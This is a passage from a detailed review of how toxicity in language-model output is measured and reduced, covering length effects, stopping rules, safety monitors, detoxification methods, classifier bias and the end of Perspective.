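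*TrustLDM* (2026) reports a larger increase for diffusion language models, which fill in a text of a preset length over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Without added context, a measure of unsafe output rose from about 1% at 128 or 256 tokens to about 14% at 1,024. If the first figure applies to 256 tokens and every token carried the same risk, a text four times as long would reach only about 4%. The preset length must therefore also have changed what the models wrote. Unsafe output also includes harmful instructions in polite language, so the result is only indirect evidence about toxicity.

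*TrustLDM* also shows that a low score for unsafe output can be misleading when the texts are very long. When the researchers placed extra text after the space the model had to fill, unsafe output peaked at around 512 tokens and fell sharply at 1,024. The longest texts were often repetitive or meaningless, so they contained fewer coherent harmful answers.

### How prompts and scoring could explain the conflict

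The position of the toxic passage depends on the prompt. *GLaM* notes that toxicity in RealToxicityPrompts tends to occur late in the original sentences. This seems to contradict Lahnala and colleagues, but may not, because a prompt is only the first half of a sentence. An insult late in the sentence would come soon after the model starts writing, probably within a dozen tokens. The text then turns to other subjects, and later words are more likely to be harmless.

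A request for an insult has a similar effect. ChatGPT can put the insult in its first sentence and fill the rest of a 500-word answer with milder material. If most of the risk comes at the start, random stopping mainly removes harmless text.

Classifiers complicate the comparison because they give one score to the whole text. A longer text can score higher because it adds an offensive word, or lower because harmless sentences surround one. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues repeated each short answer 25 times, making it about as long as the 500-word answers. The repeated insults scored slightly higher than the originals, so length alone did not lower the score. The longer answers must have been milder or have mixed insults with harmless text.

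Someone who reads the longer answer may still encounter the same insult. The average score doesn't measure how many answers contain at least one toxic passage, and by that count the 500-word answers might be no better than the short ones, or even worse.

The studies also differ in what determined a text's length. In the experiment by Lahnala and colleagues, a continuation was shorter than 20 tokens only if the model ended it. One prompt about a baseball team ended with "because it's", and a baseline model completed it with "just absurd." This text is short because it is a curt remark, and cutting a calm 20-token sentence after its second word would not produce one.

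Zhang and colleagues asked for a length in advance, which can change an answer from its first word. For the diffusion models, the researchers fixed the length before generation began. None of these studies tracked the risk from token to token within a text, so they don't show whether the hazard rises or falls. They do show that the constant hazard assumed in the simplest calculations is unlikely to hold across different prompts.

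### Cut-off words

Early stopping can also make harmless text look toxic. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that a word cut off partway can trigger a toxicity classifier. Tokens are often parts of words, so stopping in the middle of "cockatoo" may leave "cock". The paper also reports that 20 tokens can be too little context for judging a text.

Texts that a model ends by itself rarely break off like this, so comparing them with interrupted texts would overstate the toxicity of the interrupted ones. Random stopping and a fixed limit both have this problem, which researchers can avoid by deleting an incomplete last word before scoring. Missing context is harder to recover. For example, "I'm going to kill" sounds like a threat until the reader sees the next words, "some time before the train leaves".

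### Training objectives can change length

A new training objective may unintentionally change the length of a model's texts. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) found this in *TD-DPO* with models that act as therapists in conversations with autistic children. The models tended to praise wrong answers or follow a child off the subject. The researchers corrected these tendencies with DPO, using pairs of replies that differed by small edits.

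DPO reduced the unwanted agreement but also lowered the probability of the end-of-text token at the point where the reference reply ended, so the models became more likely to continue past a natural ending. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. SimPO is a variant of DPO that adjusts for length. TD-DPO, the researchers' own method, doubles the weight of tokens in the rejected reply that differ from the preferred reply and halves the weight of tokens that both replies share.

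| Training | Average tokens per reply | Replies of at least 30 tokens | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.5 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| The same, then DPO | 17.8 | 10.4% | 4.1% |
| The same, then SimPO | 7.9 | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| The same, then TD-DPO | 7.8 | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The DPO loss can have this effect because it lowers the probability of every token in a rejected reply, including the end-of-text token. It also raises the probability of that token after the preferred reply, which could cancel out the decrease but evidently did not in this experiment.

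The training pairs may have contributed, since preferred replies averaged 16.3 characters and rejected ones 12.8. A model could learn from such pairs to write longer replies. But training with SimPO on the same pairs produced slightly shorter replies than ordinary fine-tuning did, so the pairs alone don't determine the length.

A change in length of this size could distort a toxicity test, although Lai and colleagues did not measure toxicity. At a hazard of 0.001 per token, a 9.5-token reply has a 0.95% chance of being toxic and a 17.8-token reply has a 1.76% chance. DPO would have to lower the hazard by 46% to keep the share of toxic replies the same. A test that cuts every continuation at 20 tokens would miss most of the extra text, but users of a chatbot would see it.

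The opposite error is also possible, as Lahnala and colleagues recognised when they found that their less toxic model produced shorter texts. Researchers who compare objectives should therefore report output length alongside toxicity, or score texts of equal length.

### A stopping rule that ignores content

Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Truncation*, tested a program that ends long answers early. The program was meant to remove unnecessary text, not toxicity, but the study shows what readers lose when a stopping rule ignores the content.

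At each step, the program considers how many tokens the model has written and how uncertain the model is about the next one. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities, $H_t$. It then raises the score of the best stop token (a token that ends the answer) by

$$1.1\,g(H_t)\,\ell(t)\,m_t$$

The gate $g$ rises from 0 to 1 as entropy increases, the ramp $\ell$ rises from 0 to 1 as the answer gets longer, and $m_t$ is how far the stop token's score is below the most likely token's. The program always picks the highest-scoring token, so it ends the answer when the amount added to the stop token's score exceeds $m_t$, which happens when $1.1\,g(H_t)\,\ell(t)>1$.

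The gap $m_t$ cancels out of this condition, so the program doesn't take into account whether the model is in the middle of an explanation or about to finish. In practice, it ended an answer at the first token after about the 380th where entropy exceeded 0.55. A choice between two words with probabilities of 76% and 24% has about that entropy, so answers rarely continued long past the 380th token.

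On a standard set of test questions, the program removed between 20% and 34% of the tokens, depending on the model. About half the answers were too short to be affected. The researchers examined 17 answers from Mistral-7B in detail. The program had cut off eight of them, seven in the middle of a sentence. These eight answers contained 12 sentences that repeated earlier material, and the program removed none of them. The 56 sentences it removed all contained new material.

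On 24 more prompts per model, another language model estimated how much of each original answer the shortened version covered. A score of 1 means complete coverage, but the estimate is imperfect, so even an unchanged answer scores slightly below 1.

| Model | Tokens removed | Coverage, original answer | Coverage, shortened answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.0% | 0.958 | 0.785 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.3% | 0.988 | 0.886 |
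| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.3% | 0.989 | 0.753 |

The researchers compared each shortened answer with the same number of tokens from the start of the original. The two had identical coverage because the program's output was always the beginning of the original answer. This comparison would also suit random stopping, which can only shorten the text that the model would have written. Random stopping would do more damage to short answers than this program does. With a 0.1% chance of stopping at each token, it would interrupt about a third of long answers before token 385, where the program made its first cuts in the detailed check.

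Automatic measures can underestimate such losses. The program met the researchers' preset standard for similarity to the original answers, despite the missing sentences. In another experiment, Alyosify and colleagues omitted only sentences that seemed to repeat earlier ones. Automatic tests again gave good results, but the researchers read 936 of the omissions and judged that 59% had harmed the answer. A test of random stopping would therefore need human readers.

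### Stopping when a text looks toxic

Davidov and colleagues proved that the best stopping rule in their framework is deterministic, then tested their content-dependent rule on RealToxicityPrompts. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an unusual choice because it is a mathematics model. The model completed 500 prompts for training the probe and another 500 for the test. Claude, a language model from Anthropic, judged whether each full sentence, including the prompt, was toxic.

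The program replaced a text with a fixed refusal if the probe's estimate fell below a threshold. When the threshold discarded 30% of the texts, all the remaining ones were non-toxic. The best rule based only on the prompt had to discard 60% to achieve the same result.

The perfect result is based on the roughly 350 texts that remained after the program had discarded 30%. Even if none of them was toxic, the true rate could be as high as about 0.9%, at the 95% confidence level. The program must also have discarded some harmless texts unless exactly 30% of all the texts were toxic. If 20% were toxic, for example, a third of the discarded texts were harmless.

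The prompt alone was enough for some of the task. Perspective scores about 22% of the prompts in the full collection as toxic, and Claude probably judges a whole sentence toxic if its prompt is. But the rules that judged only the prompt also had this information, so the probe's advantage over them suggests that the continuation provided useful evidence as it developed. The experiment did not include a random stopping rule or a fixed length limit.

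A probe needs access to the model's activations, but a separate classifier can monitor the text as it appears. A classifier trained only on complete responses may be unreliable on unfinished ones. A 2025 system called the streaming content monitor avoids this problem by training on labels for individual tokens as well as for whole responses. Its training set, FineHarm, contains about 29,000 prompts with responses.

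The streaming monitor had a macro F1 score above 0.95 after reading, on average, the first 18% of a response. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful responses that the monitor catches. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses. If a test set contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses and the monitor made the same number of mistakes on each, a score of 0.95 would mean that it stopped 5% of the harmless responses and missed 5% of the harmful ones. Other mixtures of errors could give the same score, so a developer can't work out from macro F1 alone how many harmless responses the monitor would stop.

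The monitor's developers also used it to label text for safety training, and the resulting model scored higher on harmlessness than one trained with DPO. The same classifier can therefore help stop harmful text and change the model that writes it.

### How many false alarms to accept

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues designed CRC Monitor to let a developer choose a limit on false alarms before using it, and evaluated it in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026). CRC stands for conformal risk control, a statistical method for keeping an error rate below a chosen limit.

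A classifier gives each step of a conversation a safety score, and the monitor stops the conversation as soon as the score falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers try many values on labelled conversations and measure how often each one stops a safe conversation. They add a margin to the measured rate because it may, by chance, be lower than the rate on new data. They then choose the highest threshold whose adjusted rate is within the allowed limit.

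*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives the results for FineHarm with a limit of 20%. The limit was apparently the same for the other collection, Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, in which people try to provoke harmful answers. The article compares CRC Monitor with e-valuator, a more complicated monitor that uses all the scores so far. The last row, calculated for comparison, shows the results of stopping one conversation in five at random.

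| Monitor and collection | Safe conversations stopped | Harmful conversations caught | Average point of a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRC Monitor, FineHarm | at most 20% | 99.5% | after 14% |
| CRC Monitor, red-teaming | apparently at most 20% | 32% | after 26% |
| e-valuator, red-teaming | apparently at most 20% | 54% | after 55% |
| Random choice, any collection | 20% | 20% | any point |

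CRC Monitor did far better than chance on FineHarm but only moderately better on the red-teaming conversations. Its advantage over chance was larger if it stopped far fewer safe conversations than the limit allowed. Much of the difference between the collections may be due to the classifiers. The researchers used a model trained to detect harm in FineHarm for that collection, but used Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, for the red-teaming conversations.

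CRC Monitor's earlier alarms on the red-teaming conversations are only partly an advantage, because each monitor's average covers just the harmful conversations it caught. CRC Monitor may have caught mainly conversations that were obviously harmful from the start, while e-valuator also caught some that became harmful later.

A limit of 20% would seriously disrupt an ordinary chatbot. If 10 of every 1,000 conversations are harmful, the monitor may stop up to 198 of the 990 safe ones. At that limit, about 95% of its alarms would be false even if it caught all 10 harmful conversations. A lower limit would stop fewer safe conversations but let more harmful ones continue.

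Even a correct alarm may come too late to keep the user from reading toxic text. Many chatbots display text as they write it, so if a monitor reacts after 18% of a 200-token response, the user could already have read 36 tokens. Holding back the text until the monitor has checked it would prevent this but delay the response.

### Changing the next word instead of stopping

A program can also replace a toxic text with a less toxic one. In one method tested in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, the model writes continuations until a classifier gives one a toxicity score below 0.01. If none scores that low within the maximum number of attempts, the program uses the lowest-scoring one. For example, if half of all continuations scored below 0.01 and the maximum were four, the program would need about 1.9 attempts on average and would find no suitable text in 6% of cases. The user always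 gets a complete text, but the developer pays for the extra attempts.

Rectification, which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids starting again. *Successor Features for Efficient Multisubject Controlled Text Generation* (2023) explains that the method lowers a token's probability according to the chance that the token will lead to an undesired text. It is based on dead ends, which are unfinished texts whose probability of ending badly is at least a chosen value.

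The method estimates the danger by giving a reward of −1 when a text ends badly and 0 otherwise. The value $Q$ of a token is the expected future reward after choosing it. If later rewards count in full, $Q$ is the negative of the estimated chance of a bad ending. Rectification limits the token's probability to $1+Q$.

If a slur is certain to make the text toxic, $Q$ is −1 and the slur's probability must fall to 0. If a word has a 30% chance of leading to a bad ending, its probability is capped at 0.7, so a probability of 0.9 would fall to 0.7 but a probability of 0.2 would not change. The method therefore lowers a token's probability only when the token is both likely and risky enough, and the model continues with the remaining words.

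After "she's full of", a monitor that predicts an obscenity might discard the whole sentence. Rectification could remove the obscenity from the possible next words and let the model write "water" or "ideas". A false alarm also does less harm, since the reader gets a different word instead of no text. But rectification needs access to the next-token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide in full, and it must estimate the risk of many possible words at every step.

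## What human raters and audits show about toxicity scores

Almost all the reductions in toxicity described so far were measured by a classifier's score. The score matters only to the extent that readers would agree with it, and training can lower it by changing text that nobody would have objected to. The most thorough check is *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, a 2021 study in which DeepMind researchers asked people to rate the output of several detoxified models.

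### Three remedies applied to one model

The DeepMind researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of web pages. They retrained it on versions of C4 without the documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. They also tried the output filter described earlier, with a classifier other than Perspective and at most four attempts per text, and PPLM (plug and play language models), which shifts the model's activations during generation to lower a probe's estimate of toxicity. The table shows toxicity probabilities on RealToxicityPrompts.

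| Remedy | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Training filter at 0.2 (85% of documents left) | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Training filter at 0.1 (57% left) | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Training filter at 0.05 (22% left) | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output filter | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| PPLM | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Strictest training filter, output filter and PPLM | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

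The output filter beat even the strictest training filter, and it required no retraining of the language model. The untreated model was trained on C4, where only 0.6% of documents score 0.5 or more for toxicity, against 4.3% in GPT-2's training collection. Yet its toxicity probabilities after prompts were close to those of the smallest GPT-2 (0.88 and 0.48). The two models differ in other ways, but a sevenfold cut in openly toxic training documents seems to make little difference when a prompt leads towards an insult.

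The strictest training filter removed 78% of the documents, so most of what it removed was harmless, and the model trained on the rest was much less capable. Accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, below the 41.9% of an unfiltered model less than a third the size. Perplexity rose from about 10 to 12 on documents that Perspective scored below 0.1 for toxicity, and from about 14 to 34 on documents scored 0.5 or more. A developer may welcome the second increase, since a model that predicts insults badly is less likely to write them, but the first only makes the model worse at predicting harmless text.

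### Where raters and the classifier parted

For the human ratings, the researchers chose 300 continuations from each model. A random sample would have contained very few high-scoring texts, so they included more of them and corrected for this when calculating averages. At least three people from a pool of 49 rated each text. The raters saw the prompt but judged only whether the continuation added to its toxicity.

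Average human toxicity ratings fell along with average Perspective scores as the detoxification methods became stronger, so at least these methods did reduce toxicity. Raters also found the detoxified text nearly as grammatical and comprehensible as the original.

Among individual continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, however, raters judged far fewer toxic than the scores implied, and the gap widened with each added remedy. According to DeepMind's summary of *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, the average Perspective score of these texts stayed around 0.85 while the average human rating fell almost to zero. Perspective gave a score of 0.95 to one of them, an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons. The evidence is thin for the most heavily treated model, because only three of its texts fell in the highest score band.

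A high toxicity score is weaker evidence of toxicity when toxic text is rare. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a collection with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts. If a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of toxicity in such a collection, that score is nine times as common among toxic texts as among non-toxic ones. When 10% of a model's texts are toxic, the odds that a text scored 0.9 is toxic are 9 × 0.1/0.9, or even. When 1% are toxic, the chance falls to 8%, and when 0.1% are, it falls below 1%. So even if the classifier's behaviour never changed, most texts it scored 0.9 would be false alarms once fewer than 10% of the model's texts were toxic.

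The DeepMind researchers call Perspective's scores calibrated, while Hartmann and colleagues call them uncalibrated. The same arithmetic may explain the disagreement, because a score can match the share of toxic texts in one collection and be far too high in another.

Human ratings are also imperfect. The DeepMind raters' agreement for the untreated model was 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They disagreed over sarcasm, quotations of abuse and crime reports. One continuation about a man struck and killed by a motorbike got three "not toxic" ratings, two "not sure" and two "toxic". Rating toxic text is also unpleasant, which is one reason most studies rely on classifiers and ask people to check only a small sample. In a survey during the project, 62% of the raters said that the work at some point affected their well-being more than similar tasks without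 toxic language.

### Groups that lose more than others

Perspective's false alarms are concentrated in text containing certain words. In the untreated model's output, 0.7% of all continuations contained the word "gay", but 4.1% of those Perspective scored above 0.5 did. After the strictest training filter, the share among high-scoring continuations was 30.2%. One of the researchers read 50 flagged continuations and judged a third of them toxic, a third harmless and a third unclear.

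Filtering the training text with a classifier like this leaves the model with less text about some groups. The researchers measured the effect with sentences from BOLD, the collection of Wikipedia openings. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised both losses, but more for women. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

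Toxicity scores vary with dialect as well as subject. Perspective scored 27.9% of tweets in African-American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English. Only about 0.07% of C4's documents are in African-American English, and the model trained without filtering already predicted it worse than White-aligned English (a loss of 5.53 against 4.77). Filtering the training data widened this difference.

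The researchers then used the tweets as prompts and compared scores with human ratings:

| Model and prompt dialect | Toxicity probability (Perspective) | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, African-American English | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Unfiltered, White-aligned English | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Strictest training filter, African-American English | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Strictest training filter, White-aligned English | 0.14 | 0.04 |

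The two columns measure different things, since toxicity probability depends on the worst of 25 continuations, but they also give different results for the dialects. By Perspective's scores, the model was more toxic after prompts in African-American English, while human raters found no clear difference in 100 samples per row. A developer who relied on the scores might filter even more heavily to close a gap that readers do not see, making the model worse at African-American English.

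Audits of Perspective outside language-model research found similar faults. Hartmann and colleagues collect several examples, including an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10 while its English equivalent scored 0.97. Because Jigsaw did not publish who its annotators were or exactly how they worked, outsiders who measure such differences cannot trace their causes.

### How perplexity can hide a missing subject

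Perplexity is the usual check on what detoxification costs, and the DeepMind researchers proved that it can miss a drastic change. Their argument concerns an output filter that accepts each text $x$ with probability $c(x)$ and otherwise tries again. If $p(x)$ is the original model's probability for the text, the filtered program writes it with probability

$$p_c(x)=\frac{p(x)\,c(x)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the average chance of acceptance, which cannot exceed 1. Suppose that every text, however bad its score, has at least a chance $\varepsilon$ of acceptance. Then $p_c(x)\ge\varepsilon\,p(x)$. Taking negative logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens $n$ gives

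$$-\frac{1}{n}\ln p_c(x)\;\le\;-\frac{1}{n}\ln p(x)-\frac{\ln\varepsilon}{n}$$

The filter can therefore raise the loss per token by at most $-\ln(\varepsilon)/n$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $n=100$, this limit is 0.023, so perplexity rises by at most 2.3%.

A badly biased filter might accept only one in ten texts about women but every text on other subjects. If half of the original model's texts were about women, only 9% of the filtered texts would be. Yet the perplexity of a 100-token text about a woman would rise by just 1.7%. The perplexity of other texts would fall slightly, so the average rise across the original model's texts would be about 0.5%, too small to notice in most experiments.

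This is because the filter makes one decision per text, while perplexity averages the effect of that decision over all the tokens. Even $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$, which in practice bans the subject, adds at most 0.18 to the loss per token for a 100-token text and 0.018 for a 1,000-token one.

The proof covers only output filters, but the researchers extend the concern to filters on training data with a thought experiment. If a model matched its training data perfectly, filtering its output and training a new model on the result would be the same as filtering the original training data. The new model would have the same small rise in loss and the same missing subjects. Real training is less exact, so the thought experiment is a reason for caution rather than a proof. A large rise in loss for one group, as happened with African-American English, shows that the group has lost out, but a small rise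 does not rule out harm. Counting how often the model still writes about the group would be a more direct test.

### Training and testing with the same classifier

Toxicity scores can also be too low when the classifier that scores the texts was used to supply the reward or filter the data. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 texts are toxic and that a classifier catches 180 of them. Training that eliminates everything the classifier flags leaves 20 toxic texts among 820. The true rate is 2.4%, but the rate measured by the classifier is zero. A second classifier that also catches 90% of toxic texts, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's, would catch 18 of the 20. If it was trained on the same comments as the first, it may miss most of them.

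Classifiers independent of Perspective are hard to find. Detoxify, the most common open alternative, was trained on data released for three public competitions by Jigsaw, which also develops Perspective. The choice of test classifier can greatly affect results. IF-Guide's measured improvement fell by more than half under a second classifier.

The DeepMind study offers some direct evidence on whether a classifier becomes less trustworthy after researchers use it for filtering. Its researchers used a BERT classifier to filter output and Perspective to select training text, and calculated the correlation between each classifier's scores and human ratings.

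| Model | Correlation of BERT with raters | Correlation of Perspective with raters |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Strictest training filter (uses Perspective) | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Output filter (uses BERT) | 0.62 | 0.35 |

The middle row fits the expected pattern, since Perspective lost more of its agreement with raters than BERT did. The last row does not, because filtering with BERT lowered Perspective's agreement but not BERT's. Reusing a classifier is a risk, but these figures do not show that it is the main reason scores and ratings diverge.

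Quark used Perspective for both its reward and its test scores, so Lu and colleagues added a human comparison. They took 100 prompts from each of two datasets and showed raters pairs of continuations from different models. Three raters judged each pair for toxicity, relevance to the prompt and fluency.

Raters also found Quark less toxic than the original model, so its advantage was not limited to Perspective's scores. Its tie with PPO is less informative. Raters found neither continuation less toxic in about three quarters of those comparisons, presumably because both were harmless, and with 100 prompts a real difference of several percentage points could easily go undetected. Perspective's toxicity probabilities for the two methods differed by only about one point. A human study large enough to confirm a large reduction in toxicity can still be too small to rank two methods that both work,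 as this one was.

Hartmann and colleagues describe how Perspective is used at both the start and the end of a model's development. Google and DeepMind have reported filtering pretraining data with it, and researchers then use it to grade the finished models. If the filter wrongly removes harmless text by gay writers, a later test with Perspective will not reveal the loss, because toxicity scores don't measure what is missing from the training data.

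### Implied hate

The texts that a classifier misses are often hostile statements without hostile words, such as a claim that some group is poor because its members don't value education. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, tested whether DExperts, a method that changes only the decoding, can suppress them. DExperts uses two helper models, an "expert" that has trained on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" that has trained on toxic ones. At each step it computes

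$$p(w)\propto p_{\text{base}}(w)\left(\frac{p_{\text{expert}}(w)}{p_{\text{anti}}(w)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

In the earlier example with a toxic word (0.2) and neutral words A (0.5) and B (0.3), suppose the expert gives the three words probabilities of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35, and the anti-expert gives them 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. With $\alpha=1.5$, the setting in the study, the toxic word's probability drops to 0.003. But in a politely worded slur, every word is ordinary. If the expert and anti-expert give each word similar probabilities, the ratio between them is close to 1 and the model's output probabilities barely change.

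Surana and colleagues applied DExperts to the smallest GPT-2. On RealToxicityPrompts, 4.2% of the unmodified model's continuations scored 0.5 or more on Perspective, and none did with DExperts. They then used prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements that disparage 13 minority groups without slurs or swearing. On these prompts, 1.5% of continuations still scored 0.5 or more with DExperts.

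The paper interprets the 1.5 points as a gap in robustness between explicit and implied toxicity. A gap in that direction is plausible given how the method works, but the experiment cannot measure its size. The paper reports no ToxiGen results for GPT-2 without DExperts, so the method may have removed most of the toxicity on those prompts or very little. The continuations were also 30 tokens long instead of 20. Most importantly, Perspective scored the continuations and tends to miss implied hate, so the 98.5% that passed may include many that a reader would find hateful.

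The study's speed figures need similar care. A continuation took 2.0 seconds with DExperts and 0.2 seconds without it, a serious delay for a chatbot. Running three models of equal size should take about three times as long as running one, so some of the tenfold increase probably comes from the implementation. On ToxiGen the time rose to 3.2 seconds, which Surana and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the prompts. But DExperts performs the same calculation for every token, and 50% more tokens would raise the time from 2.0 to 3.0 seconds.

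### Sampling settings as a confound

The DExperts runs also penalized repeated words, while the GPT-2 baseline did not. Such differences matter because sampling settings can change toxicity even when the model stays the same. In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) had two models, GPT-2 Large and CTRL, write up to 200 tokens after each of 5,000 story prompts and the 5,000 most toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. They varied one setting at a time and averaged the Perspective scores.

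After story prompts, toxicity rose with temperature and with larger values of $k$ in top-k sampling. With nucleus sampling, it hardly changed until $p$ reached about 0.9 for GPT-2 and 0.8 for CTRL. After the toxic prompts, these trends reversed, and settings that favoured the most probable words gave more toxic text. Beam search, which looks for the most probable text as a whole, gave especially toxic text after these prompts.

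The reversal makes sense if toxic words are improbable after an ordinary prompt and probable after a hostile one. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each word's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the three-word example, the toxic word falls from 0.2 to 0.11. A toxic word with a probability of 0.9, beside neutral words with 0.06 and 0.04, rises to 0.99. The same change would therefore appear to reduce toxicity on ordinary prompts and increase it on hostile ones.

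How much $k$ affects the score depends on the range of $k$. Between $k=10$ and $k=40$, GPT-2's average score after story prompts stayed between 0.206 and 0.216, and after toxic prompts it fell from 0.492 to 0.470. A small mismatch in $k$ would not explain the large reductions from Quark or DPO, but it could change the ranking of methods with similar scores.

Xu and colleagues also suggest that GPT-2 amplifies the toxicity of its training text, which had an average score of only 0.133. They argue that GPT-2 gives too much probability to rare words, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because sampling from only the ten most probable words still gave a score of 0.216. Stories may contain more violence and swearing than the average web page, in which case the comparison is weak evidence of amplification.

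### Retraining and the end of Perspective

Scores for the same texts under the same settings have changed because Jigsaw retrained the classifier. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all of RealToxicityPrompts, and the number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 moved the other way. The number of complete sentences scoring in the top quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to about 5,000.

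Scoring new continuations while keeping the published prompt labels can make models look less toxic. The 10,000 reclassified prompts are mild by the new standard, so they lower the average toxicity of the "toxic" group. Moving them to the non-toxic group raises the average in both groups, because they are milder than most toxic prompts but harsher than most non-toxic ones. Pozzobon and colleagues found that models did look more toxic in both groups when prompts and continuations were labelled with the same version of the classifier.

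Rescoring also changed how models ranked. HELM, a public comparison of language models, had scored 37 models as they were added. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts in April 2023, when HELM was only about six months old. The measured share of toxic output changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. An OpenAI model, text-curie-001, rose from 35th place to 23rd. The researchers recommend releasing generated texts, recording the date of scoring and rescoring every older text before comparing it with a new one.

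Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, or about 85 English words, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation did not mention. A 20-token continuation fits within that limit, but most of a 500-word answer would go unscored. If the limit applied when Zhang and colleagues scored long ChatGPT answers, the lower scores reflect only the beginnings of those answers, and their check with repeated insults would have covered only the first few repetitions. Tests of random stopping would have the same problem, because a classifier that scores only the beginning of a text cannot measure how much late toxicity a stopping rule prevents.

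Rescoring text with Perspective will be impossible after the service closes at the end of 2026. Jigsaw stopped considering access requests in February 2026 and will not help users move to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. New classifiers can be compared with these scores, but the collection has no scores for text from new models.

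No single tool has taken Perspective's place. Hartmann and colleagues review the main candidates and find faults in all of them:

| Tool | How it differs from Perspective | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Open, covers 7 languages instead of 18 | Takes over Jigsaw's definition and treats swearing as toxic whatever its intent |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Free, sorts text into 13 fixed categories | OpenAI can change the model behind the same name |
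| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Open models that take a written policy as input | Results depend on the wording of the policy, which users seldom record as a version |

They advise researchers to use human labels where possible, or open classifiers with calibrated scores. They also cite AILuminate, a public benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, as an example of a measure with numbered versions. AILuminate is not a toxicity classifier, so its results could not continue the old series of scores.

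### Rare failures and the limits of 25 samples

A standard test draws 25 continuations per prompt, which is too few to reveal an uncommon failure. If each response to a prompt has an independent chance $p$ of being toxic, all 25 are clean with probability $(1-p)^{25}$:

| Chance that a response is toxic | Chance that 25 responses are all clean | Average number of responses up to the first toxic one |
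|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 10 |
| 1% | 78% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 97.5% | 1,000 |
| 0.0001% | 99.998% | 1,000,000 |

If a model gives 25 clean responses to a prompt, its true rate of toxic responses to that prompt could still be as high as 11%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean responses. A test with 10,000 prompts and 25 responses each produces 250,000 responses, which is enough to estimate the average rate well, but the average does not show which prompts lead to a toxic response one time in a hundred.

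*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* proposes a different measure for individual prompts, the time to unsafe sampling $T$, which is the number of responses up to and including the first unsafe one. For a new prompt, the method computes a lower bound $\hat L$, chosen so that $T\ge\hat L$ for about 90% of prompts. If $\hat L$ is 200, a developer can expect at least 199 safe responses before the first unsafe one. A prompt with an $\hat L$ of 3 needs stricter checks.

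To produce the estimate, the researchers first train a model to predict $T$ from the prompt. They then correct its predictions using fresh prompts. For each prompt tested, a program generates responses until it produces an unsafe one or reaches a limit. Statisticians call the unfinished cases censored, as when a patient is still alive at the end of a medical trial. Testing every prompt to a high limit would take too much computation, so the program tests a random selection and weights each result. If it tests a quarter of the prompts of a certain kind, each failure among them counts four times. Prompts that take more computation to test have a lower chance of selection. The researchers set these chances to keep the average weight as small as the compute budget allows, because large weights make the correction unreliable.

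Researchers used Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, to generate about 30 million responses to prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The corrected estimates held for close to 90% of prompts at every budget they tried. The uncorrected predictions were too cautious, and a simpler way of allocating the budget gave invalid estimates when the budget was small.

The guarantee holds on average over prompts like those in the calibration set. It may fail if users start asking different questions, and it does not ensure 90% within a subgroup, such as the prompts that received a high $\hat L$. The measure also includes the classifier's mistakes, because Detoxify's labels determined which responses counted as toxic. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, a model that never writes anything toxic will still appear to fail after 1,000 responses on average. To measure toxicity better in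 models that rarely produce it, researchers need to check flagged responses by hand as well as generate more responses.
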